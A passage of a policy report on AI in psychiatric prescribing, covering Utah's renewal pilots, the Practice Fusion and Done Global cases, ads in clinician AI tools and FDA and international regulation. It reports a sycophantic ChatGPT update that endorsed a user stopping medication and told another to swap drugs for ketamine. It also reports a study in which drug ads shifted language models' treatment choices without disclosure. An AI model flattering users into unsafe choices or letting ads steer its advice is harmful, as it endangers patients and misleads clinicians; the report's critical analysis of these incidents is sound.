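| Refuses whenever in doubt | 965 | 0 | 97.0% | No |

The second program makes 30 people wait for a clinician and protects the five who should not get the drug. Most patients would presumably prefer it, yet it would fail. Utah could avoid this by not scoring cases that the software hands to a clinician, but then a company could raise its score by handing over anything difficult. That would be safe, but it would make the score even less informative.

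A very high pass mark may also put pressure on the reviewers. If two doctors agree about 97% of the time, as the state's slides and Doctronic's figure together suggest, software cannot easily agree with them 99% of the time on the same cases. It might reach 99% if the cases were easier, or if automation bias led reviewers to accept the software's decisions. Legion should therefore have clinicians decide before they see the software's answer, even if this lowers the score.

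### Measuring refusals and what happens afterwards

Utah needs to know what share of unsafe requests the software catches. Doctronic's monthly reports must already give separate agreement rates for the requests it accepts and denies, and the state should publish both. But ordinary requests include too few dangerous cases to measure that share precisely. If 5 of 1,000 patients should be refused and the software stops 4 of them, the true share it catches could be from about 28% to 99%.

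Testers could fill this gap by submitting 300 invented requests, each with a danger that the questions ought to reveal, such as a new pregnancy, or a week without sleep along with a spending spree. If the software stopped all 300, the true miss rate on cases like these would probably be below 1%. The testers should vary how openly the patient describes the problem, because someone who is becoming manic may report feeling wonderful.

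Agreement with clinicians is also weak evidence of how patients fare, because a reviewer usually sees only the information the software collected. If the software's questions left out alcohol, the reviewer may approve the same unsafe renewal. Companies should contact patients after perhaps one month and three months to ask about mood, side effects, missed doses and emergency care. Doctronic's benchmarks for the later stages include patient satisfaction and renewal time, which are useful but would not reveal a relapse.

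A comparison group would make the follow-up far more useful. Utah could randomly assign eligible patients who agree to take part to either renewal by software or prompt renewal by a clinician. If the software group had fewer gaps in treatment than the clinician group and no more relapses or emergencies, that would support the state's argument about access. A trial of a few thousand people would be too small to measure suicide attempts reliably, so monitoring would have to continue after it ended.

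### Whether the drug should continue

A renewal can be safe but still be a poor decision if the patient no longer needs the drug. Comparing the software with doctors will not reveal such renewals if the doctors also renew out of habit, as many did with antipsychotics in the French care-home audit.

Doctronic's formulary includes metoclopramide, a drug for nausea that can cause tardive dyskinesia. Its US label advises against taking it for more than 12 weeks, and a single 90-day renewal is longer than that. Under the agreement, Doctronic will limit the number of renewals for each drug according to the standard of care, so the system may well block a 90-day renewal of metoclopramide. Antidepressants have no such cut-off, and whether to continue one depends on the patient's history, how they feel about the drug and what happened when they last tried to stop.

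Utah's main protection is a limit on how many renewals patients can have before they see a clinician. This helps only if the clinician uses the visit to ask whether the drug is still worth taking. An auditor could check by counting how many patients had that conversation in the past year and how many then reduced or stopped the drug. There is no correct number, but if almost nobody stops, the visits have probably become a formality.

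The pilots may also make continuing a drug easier than stopping it. The software cannot change a dose, which is sensible because tapering an antidepressant needs supervision. But a patient could renew the drug in minutes, while one who wants to stop has to wait for an appointment. An April news item in Simplify's *Legion Health* gives the median wait for a psychiatrist as 67 days. Many people facing that wait would renew for another three months and perhaps forget about stopping. Legion could make this less likely by asking at every renewal whether the patient would like to discuss stopping, and giving those who say yes an early appointment.

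## Court cases and reported incidents

Utah's pilots produce counts of renewals but little detail about how a renewal goes wrong. Court cases and incident reports can provide that detail. Prosecutors can obtain a company's emails, so a case may reveal exactly who made a bad decision and why. A case also proves that such a failure can happen, but it is almost no guide to how often failures happen, because a case exists only if someone notices the harm and thinks it worth pursuing. A patient who spends a year on the wrong antidepressant without complaint will rarely appear in one.

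The evidence also varies in strength. A company's signed admission or a jury's verdict is much stronger evidence than a settlement in which the company admits nothing, and a screenshot posted online is weaker still.

### An alert paid for by an opioid maker

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping medical records and charged drug companies to place alerts in it. Such alerts were legal if they followed medical guidelines, according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. In 2016, an opioid maker agreed to pay nearly $1 million for an alert about pain. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted that the alert was meant to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which carry a greater risk of overdose than short-acting ones. That statement calls the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X", but the department's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive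 Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations* names it as Purdue Pharma, which sold OxyContin.

Practice Fusion and Purdue first discussed software that would screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped that idea and built the sales alert. Practice Fusion calculated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. Staff kept this calculation out of the written proposal, and one executive wrote that the goal was to "sell it as a study".

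The alert had three parts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain if a patient scored four or more twice within three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third directed the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, surgery and opioids. Purdue's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to appear as an option. The chief medical officer who approved the change had no experience of prescribing them.

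Each treatment on the menu suits some patients, but the alert left out the information doctors needed to choose between them. Staff at both companies had read new federal guidelines that favored non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and advised starting any opioid in its immediate-release form. The menu still presented every option as equal, even for patients who had never taken an opioid.

The contract prohibited encouraging the use of any Purdue product, and the alert named none. The alert could still benefit Purdue, which by its own account had 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids. A rule against brand names would therefore not have stopped the scheme.

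The alert appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison cannot show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because doctors who treat more patients in pain would also see it more often. In December 2016, a Purdue lawyer expressed reservations about the program and considered pausing it, but it ran for another two years.

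The investigation of Practice Fusion grew out of a lawsuit over an unrelated death. Seven Days reports that Annette Monachelli, a Vermont innkeeper, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013. Her husband sued her doctor, whose electronic records showed an order for a brain scan that nobody had carried out. The federal lawyer defending the clinic suspected its software, which another company had made, and his office went on to investigate other records companies, including Practice Fusion. Prosecutors acknowledged that they might not have discovered Practice Fusion's scheme without the lawsuit. Tens of thousands of doctors used Practice Fusion's software, so regulators should not count on users to notice commercial influence.

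In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims, including claims about 13 other alerts that drug companies had paid for. The claims about those 13 alerts remain allegations, because Practice Fusion admitted only to the opioid scheme. The company removed all its paid alerts, and the agreement required it to publish documents about its conduct and get an independent body's approval before running another sponsored alert. Purdue pleaded guilty to the conspiracy in November 2020. A former Practice Fusion sales executive later admitted deleting hundreds of files relevant to the investigation.

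### Who should pay for prescribing software

The case supports a rule that a company selling a drug should not fund or write software that recommends treatments for the same condition, or decide what triggers its recommendations. Disclosure would be weaker protection, because a doctor who reads "sponsored by Purdue" still cannot tell which option the sponsor added or which warning is missing. Independent approval, as in the settlement, would help if the reviewers compared the whole alert, including who receives it, with current guidelines.

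A psychiatric version would be easy to build. An alert could prompt doctors to give every patient a depression questionnaire, then suggest adding an antipsychotic as one option, alongside psychotherapy and a change of dose, and each step would look like good care. An insurer that wants doctors to choose the cheapest drug has a similar conflict of interest, though it can reasonably favour the cheaper of two equally suitable drugs if it does so openly.

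Drug companies now advertise in AI tools for clinicians. The largest known example is OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* relays an NBC News report that about 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026. It is free to doctors, and its revenue reached $100 million in 2025, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. Drug and device companies pay for short video ads matched to the doctor's search. The Miami Herald reports that doctors see ads during the roughly five seconds they wait for an answer.

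OpenEvidence (2024) says in its advertising policy that ads and answers come from unconnected systems, that it labels ads clearly and that advertisers can never influence an answer. If so, its arrangement is very different from Practice Fusion's, where the customer helped to write the advice. But the separation protects only the answer, so a doctor who asks about treatment-resistant depression may still watch an ad for one of the options just before reading about all of them. The company can also change the policy at any time.

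Such tools can be funded without advertising. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* notes that Doximity, another service for doctors, accepts targeted drug ads, while the reference service UpToDate does not. Singh and Mello point out that subscriptions could reduce the risk, but that advertising lets clinicians use the tools even if their institutions don't subscribe. They propose separating ads from answers, labelling them, and strictly limiting the use of doctors' queries to target ads. For psychiatric drugs, the limit on targeting matters most, because a doctor may send a query during a consultation in which the patient is about to start one.

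A recent experiment shows what could happen if the separation failed. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave 12 language models 33 written cases, with or without a real, labelled drug ad placed just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. Only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers explicitly mentioned the ad.

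The ads did not clearly increase recommendations of plainly inferior drugs. They often moved the models' choice from one acceptable drug to another, which an audit that counted only contraindicated drugs would miss. In the earlier scoring formula, the ad acted as a bonus for one drug, unrelated to the patient. The researchers did not test whether this changed prescriptions, and their result applies only where the model can read the ad. They suggest running the same cases with and without promotional material, a test that a hospital could ask any vendor to do.

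OpenEvidence announced on 3 December that any US health system could build its tool into patients' electronic records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Before accepting, a hospital should find out whether clinicians will see ads in the integrated tool, and whether anything in a patient's record helps determine which ads appear.

### Done Global and prescribing by subscription

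A company can distort prescribing without using software to recommend drugs. Done Global, a California telehealth company, charged patients a monthly fee for access to clinicians who prescribed stimulants for ADHD. In November 2025, a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs and to defraud insurers. On 7 July 2026, a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) gives the investigators' account of the trial evidence.

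Done spent more than $40 million on social media ads, some of which persuaded people with other problems that they had ADHD. It limited first appointments to half the usual length and fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not go along with its prescribing. It paid others up to $60,000 a month. After the first diagnosis, an "auto-refill" feature generated a message saying the patient wanted more medication, and a prescriber signed the refill. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued while patients were hospitalized under involuntary psychiatric holds, and even after some had died.

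Brody himself prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people whom he had never assessed, or about 60 each. He said a refill took him 30 seconds because he never checked the records.

A human signed every one of these prescriptions, so requiring a clinician to approve each renewal would have changed nothing. Utah's pilots exclude stimulants, and nothing suggests that Doctronic or Legion behaves like Done. But any service that charges by the month earns more when patients stay on their drugs, and a reviewer paid per approval has little reason to refuse. Companies could instead pay reviewers for their time and protect those who refuse. A regulator could check how long each reviewer takes and how often each one refuses, which would probably have exposed Done much sooner.

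Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn Done about prescribing to their children, and Done ignored them. National pharmacy chains began blocking Done's prescriptions, but its founder, Ruthia He, set up a second company to get around the block. A renewal service therefore needs a way for families to report a danger, even when privacy law prevents the service from telling them anything in return. Regulators also need to know when a pharmacy refuses a company's prescriptions, because otherwise the company can start again under another name.

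### Chatbots and people who stop their medication

The best-known chatbot incident, which involved no drug company or prescriber, followed an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and it made the model excessively agreeable. The BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (2025) relayed a Reddit user's claim that the chatbot had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication, saying "I am so proud of you". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

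OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), documents the fault but not any harm to that user, who may have been testing the system. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, but its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the new version anyway.

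This is the same mistake as treating continued use of an antidepressant as proof that it works. Someone who has just stopped an antipsychotic and feels wonderful will probably give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to a warning. Their view a month later would be more informative, but the rating button does not collect it.

Withdrawing the update did not end such reports. Kashmir Hill described a more serious case in the New York Times article *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, began discussing with ChatGPT in May 2025 whether reality was a simulation. He told it which drugs he was taking, and it told him to give up his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug and take more ketamine, which he did. Torres gave the newspaper a transcript of more than 2,000 pages from a single week, so his case is much better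 documented than one known only from a screenshot, but we cannot tell from it how he would have fared without the chatbot.

Futurism's *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds* (2025) relies on weaker evidence, a relative's account. A woman said that her sister, who had managed schizophrenia with medication for years, stopped taking it after ChatGPT told her that she did not have the illness. The chatbot plausibly encouraged her, but people with schizophrenia often stop their medication for other reasons, and the report does not establish that ChatGPT caused her to stop.

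After the April failure, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking the release, even if the numerical results looked good. In October 2025, it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut unsatisfactory answers, by its own standards, by 65% to 80%. It also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time.

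These figures do not show how many of those people took psychiatric drugs or asked about stopping them. To find out, OpenAI and its competitors could sample conversations in which users mention stopping a psychiatric drug, while protecting their privacy, and publish how often the chatbot encouraged them to stop abruptly. They should not train chatbots to defend every prescription, because some people have good reasons to want to stop. A good answer would take those reasons seriously, explain the risk of stopping suddenly and help the person talk to their prescriber about it.

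## What regulators require

OpenAI promised its new tests for flattery voluntarily. Whether US law requires anything similar of software that influences prescribing depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device. A device's developer usually needs FDA authorisation before selling it, unless the risk is low, and must report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. Neither requirement applies to software that isn't a medical device.

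### The four criteria for exempt software

Congress created an exemption for some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a published guideline.
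3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, without directing the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets these criteria in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January. The criteria are law, but the guidance is not binding. Developers decide for themselves whether their software meets the criteria and do not have to tell the FDA.

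Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, contains dozens of examples. Drug interaction alerts and ranked lists of treatments can be exempt. Software that recommends drugs from a file of the patient's genetic variants is a device, because the FDA treats a gene sequence as a pattern under the first criterion. Adding genetic data to PETRUSHKA, as Cipriani hopes to do, could therefore make the tool ineligible for the exemption.

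Software that gives one recommendation instead of several fails the third criterion. But the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This does loosen the rules, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

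One of the FDA's examples of this leniency, relevant to dementia, is software that drafts a treatment plan, "including possible medication(s)", for a patient with cognitive impairment, based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences. A professional must review and finalise the plan. The FDA may have been thinking of drugs for memory, but the wording does not exclude antipsychotics. A developer would struggle to argue that an antipsychotic was the only appropriate option for a man who shouts at night, since somebody should first check whether he is in pain. However, the FDA would not necessarily review the software and ask the developer to justify that claim.

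### Why independent review matters

The fourth criterion explains why Congress was willing to exempt any of this software. If a doctor can see and judge the software's reasons for recommending a drug, the doctor remains responsible for the decision, and doctors are already subject to licensing boards and malpractice law. If the doctor cannot check the reasons, the software has in effect made the decision, and someone needs to test the software.

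The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, how well it performed and which patients the data came from. The software should also show the information it has about the patient and note anything missing. In the invented case of the 84-year-old man, a screen that followed this advice would have shown the doctor that the man's pain score was blank.

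The FDA takes automation bias seriously, and the bias is a focus of Cooley's analysis, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). According to the FDA's guidance, the bias grows when a decision is urgent, so software for time-critical decisions cannot be exempt. Choosing an antidepressant is not urgent in this sense, but a family doctor with a ten-minute appointment may have little more time to read about training data than an emergency doctor.

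The bigger problem is that the fourth criterion covers what the developer intends and what information doctors can see, not what doctors do with it. In the experiments with written cases, neither explanations nor citations reliably protected doctors from bad advice, so software could meet the criterion and still often mislead them. The guidance says developers may need to test usability in some cases. A test that included wrong recommendations and counted how many doctors rejected them would be much closer to the law's purpose.

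### Three products under the test

The table shows how the criteria apply to a tool that ranks antidepressants for psychiatrists, a chatbot that advises patients about their drugs, and a system that renews prescriptions.

| Criterion | Antidepressant ranking | Patient chatbot | Renewal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met, unless it uses brain scans or gene sequences | Usually met | Usually met |
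| Ordinary medical information | Met | Usually met | Met |
| Recommends to a professional | Met | Not met | Not met once it decides |
| Professional can review the basis | Depends on what the screen and documents show | Not met | Not met if the drug goes out first |
| Result | Exempt or a device | A device, if intended for medical use | Apparently a device |

The guidance contains an example very close to the first product. In it, software ranks authorised depression treatments for a professional by comparing the patient's record with a database of clinical studies. The FDA calls this software a device because the user cannot read the full study reports, and because the software does not show which studies best match the patient or the drugs' warnings and contraindications. In a nearly identical example, software that ranks cancer drugs is exempt because it supplies all this information.

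A developer could therefore move an antidepressant ranking out of FDA regulation by adding documentation and improving the display, without testing whether the ranking helps anyone. This is partly reasonable, since the extra information would help a careful psychiatrist. In the cancer example, the software must also show the basis for its ranking. For antidepressants, that should include how much weight the software gives to side effects, which developers often don't state.

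The example applies less clearly to a neural network such as AID-ME, which learned from thousands of individual patients and does not look up matching studies. The guidance accepts machine learning in principle if the developer explains the method, the data and the results. AID-ME shows the answers that most influenced each prediction, which helps, but a doctor cannot check how it calculated a 45% chance of remission from those answers.

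The chatbot does not meet the third criterion because its user is not a health professional. The FDA says that software giving treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Nurses count as health professionals, so the same program could be exempt when a care-home nurse uses it and a device when the resident's daughter does.

Federal law defines a device by its intended use, which regulators judge largely from what the maker says about the product. A chatbot sold to help people manage antidepressants is therefore a device, but a company that sells a general assistant can say it never intended medical use, even if millions of people ask about their medication. The FDA can also choose not to enforce the rules for patient software it considers low-risk.

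The renewal system decides whether the patient gets more of the drug, rather than offering a doctor options. In the later stages of the Utah pilots, it does so before any doctor reviews the renewal. On a plain reading, that makes the system a device. A system that only prepared a renewal for a doctor to approve would have a better claim to exemption, provided the doctor could check the patient's answers and actually made the decision.

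### The FDA and the Utah pilots

Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, also concludes from FDA guidance that the Doctronic system is a device. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, sees some merit in both positions, according to IT Brief UK. The system acts as a practitioner when it renews a prescription, but the FDA says it can regulate AI as a device when the AI diagnoses, treats or prevents disease. He suggests the agency might hold off on enforcement for now, as it has with medical marijuana, and could still ask the company to comply later.

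The state has not described the service consistently. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls routine renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics", but the state had to waive the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe so that the service could renew antidepressants. The need for a waiver suggests that renewal is more than administrative, and if it is the practice of medicine, it deserves the same scrutiny as a doctor's decision.

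Utah can waive its own professional conduct rules but not federal device law. The Next Web (2026) noted in April that the question of how device law applied remained unanswered, and the FDA has not publicly settled it since. In July, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while prioritising safety. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission. The lack of a public FDA decision does not amount to approval, and a later administration could take a different view of the same software.

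Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a narrower product, UpDoc, in December 2025, which shows that the federal route is open. UpDoc uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The clearance seems to conflict with the spokesperson's statement, and with a September report by MedTech Dive that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The disagreement may be about definitions. As Innolitics describes UpDoc, the language model talks to the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the treatment. A renewal service could use the same design, with a language model asking the questions and written rules determining which answers send the patient to a doctor.

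### The FDA's plans for generative AI

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI in mental health. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that the topics included clinical evidence and products that combine diagnosis with treatment. Experts wanted the FDA to distinguish products that people can buy directly from those that a clinician prescribes and oversees, and they wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products. Both requests are relevant to chatbots that discuss medication, because a company can currently avoid much regulation by describing its product as wellness support. The committee only advises, and its meeting created no new duties.

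In August 2026, FDA followed with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not even draft guidance, and the agency expressly leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The main guidance that followed FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices took years to appear.

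The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving general information to telling the user what to do, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Software that starts clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke on its own would rank above software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection. The antibiotic example suggests that officials regard at least some autonomous prescribing as a possible device function, regardless of what Utah says about the practice of medicine.

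An antidepressant renewal would be at the autonomous end of the first scale once doctors check only a sample of decisions afterwards. Its place on the second scale depends on the patient, because a wrong renewal does limited harm to most stable patients but could severely harm someone who is becoming manic or suicidal. The FDA would need to decide whether to judge the service by its typical patient or its worst plausible mistake.

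Chatbots could also rank as higher risk than their makers expect. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that software for patients may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognise an error. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as information, and the FDA would look at how a long conversation develops. Eugene Torres's exchanges with ChatGPT would be a good test case because a discussion about simulated reality led to advice about which drugs to stop.

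The paper models its proposed testing on medical training. Software would first be given standard tests of its knowledge and safety, including whether it refers too few or too many people for urgent care. It might then have to pass tests in more realistic conditions. One option is to run it on real cases while hiding its output from the people giving care, which would avoid the risk that Utah's reviewers just agree with what they see. Another is to have trained actors play patients.

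The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises developers, strongly favours this because trials are expensive and test only one version of a product. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice and that some of the monitoring may require new legal powers. For psychiatric drugs, the monitoring would have to include contacting patients, because many harms appear late or are never reported to the developer.

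The paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

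### H.R. 238 and the right to prescribe

Federal law generally allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238; U.S. Congress, 2025) would let AI count as one. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025.

According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, an AI could prescribe only if a state statute authorised it to and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. The bill is stricter than Utah's arrangement in requiring a federal review, which neither of Utah's pilots is known to have had. The pilots might also fail the state condition, since they rest on a temporary waiver rather than a statute that makes software a prescriber.

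But the bill does not limit AI to renewals, exclude antipsychotics or add any rules on consent, so those choices would fall to the states and the FDA. One federal route the bill accepts is emergency use authorisation, which requires less evidence than normal approval. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a federal standard could displace state experiments, although state authorisation would still be necessary.

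The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and PolicySoup lists it as still there. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely with a month left. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### State laws

Illinois has one of the strictest state laws on AI in mental health. Public Act 104-0054, signed in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

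The Illinois law barely applies to medication. Its list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so its main restrictions do not cover a psychiatrist who uses software to rank antidepressants. A chatbot that claims to treat depression and also advises people about their tablets could violate the law, but the violation would be the unlicensed therapy, not the medication advice. A chatbot that only answered questions about doses would probably not violate it.

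Utah mostly requires disclosure. Its general AI law, which legislators narrowed in 2025, requires licensed professionals to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI in high-risk interactions, including those that collect health data and give personal medical advice. A separate 2025 law requires chatbots that offer something like therapy to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts their makers from selling users' health information. These laws can apply to conversations about medication, but they do not require the advice to be correct. They also do not cover a doctor who privately consults an AI ranking, since the patient never interacts with the software.

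| Law or proposal | Does it reach medication? |
|---|---|
| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 | Barely; it regulates therapy and leaves out physicians |
| Utah's general AI law | Yes, if AI gives the patient personal medical advice; disclosure only |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Only when such a chatbot discusses drugs; disclosure and privacy |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | Yes, but through temporary agreements |
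| Bills in Iowa and Idaho | Potentially, if legislators pass them |

According to the Associated Press, legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes Utah's October decision on acne as the first state-regulated path for AI to issue initial prescriptions, though doctors must review every case. None of these measures is a permanent law that makes AI a prescriber.

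A licence might be stricter than a waiver if it came with examinations, inspections and a board that could withdraw it. Without those, it would mainly make permanent what Utah allows as an experiment. If neighbouring states had different rules, a company could also start in the one with the easiest conditions.

### The European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is normally at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require assessment by an independent body before sale. Antidepressant-ranking software that a developer could sell in the US without telling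 the FDA would therefore need outside review in the EU.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need this independent assessment. Developers must design these systems to keep logs automatically and allow effective human oversight, and must give users clear information about the systems' limits. Overseers need to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

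For AI in medical devices, these duties are due to start in August 2028, after the 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2027. The ordinary device rules already apply, as does a duty, in effect since August 2026, to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The European Commission has proposed changes to the device rules that would move medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that applies these duties directly, so developers of psychiatric software cannot be sure that the 2028 duties will apply to them in their present form.

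Even if fully applied, the Act would leave gaps for patients. Its duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them and its right to an explanation apply to a separate list of uses, such as access to public benefits. They do not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient whose psychiatrist uses a ranking would have to rely on national consent law or data protection law. Six months of logs would also be too little to trace many of the slower harms of antipsychotics.

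### The United Kingdom and Australia

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under rules that date from 2002. Developers can place much decision-support software in the lowest risk class and declare its compliance themselves. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes that need independent assessment. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare.

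Monitoring rules have tightened sooner than classification rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to collect safety information more systematically after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days. These requirements are useful when a device gives a dangerous dose, but someone must first recognise that the software contributed to the harm. If software ranked the options poorly and a patient spent two months on the wrong antidepressant, this would seldom look like an incident.

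Australia's exemption resembles the American one. Software does not need to be on the national register of devices if it only gives recommendations to health professionals, analyses no images or signals, and does not replace clinical judgement. But it is still legally a device, so the developer must notify the Therapeutic Goods Administration, meet basic principles of safety and performance, and report serious adverse events. This seems a better compromise than the US approach, because the regulator at least knows the software exists and can look for patterns in the reports.

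Device approval would not let software prescribe in any of these places, because their medicines laws allow only qualified professionals to prescribe. To copy the later stages of Utah's pilots, a company would need legislators to change those laws or create an exception.

### Who must do what

The table simplifies the main duties. Other laws, such as those on negligence, privacy and discrimination, may also apply.

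| Who | Before use | During use | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer of a regulated device | Obtain FDA authorisation, unless the type is exempt from it | Maintain a quality system and control changes | Report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA |
| US developer of exempt decision support | Judge whether it meets the four criteria | **Gap:** no monitoring duty to the FDA | **Gap:** no reporting duty to the FDA |
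| Company in a Utah pilot | Sign an agreement; obtain the patient's consent | Have doctors review decisions; report to the state | Report harms it learns of |
| US care home | Obtain consent before starting a psychotropic drug or raising its dose | Review drugs and attempt dose reductions | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. **Gap:** exempt software |
| EU developer of decision support | Pass an independent assessment | Monitor safety; enable logging and oversight from August 2028 | Report serious incidents |
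| EU hospital, from August 2028 | Assign trained people to oversee high-risk AI | Follow instructions and keep logs | Tell the developer and authorities |
| British developer of a device | Show that it meets the rules, often by self-declaration | Collect safety information | Report serious incidents |
| Australian developer of exempt decision support | Notify the regulator; meet basic principles | Keep meeting them | Report serious adverse events |
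| Developer of a general chatbot | **Gap:** usually nothing under device law | Disclose that it is AI, in some places | **Gap:** usually nothing under device law |

There is a serious problem that the care-home row does not show. Suppose the man who shouts at night lives in a home that buys a program to summarise the night staff's notes for the on-call doctor. The summary includes "agitated, repeatedly leaving bed" but omits that he was holding his jaw. Because the program does not recommend treatment, its developer could reasonably conclude that it is not a regulated device. The FDA's examples of exempt software include patient summaries.

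The care-home rules require the home to justify the antipsychotic, whatever software it uses, but they set no standard for the summary. The program that wrote the summary also wrote the account of agitation in the record, so an inspector who reads that account later may find that it clearly supports the prescription. The doctor on call may not notice the omission either, since psychiatrists in Maslej and colleagues' experiment rated misleading summaries much more generously than wrong recommendations.

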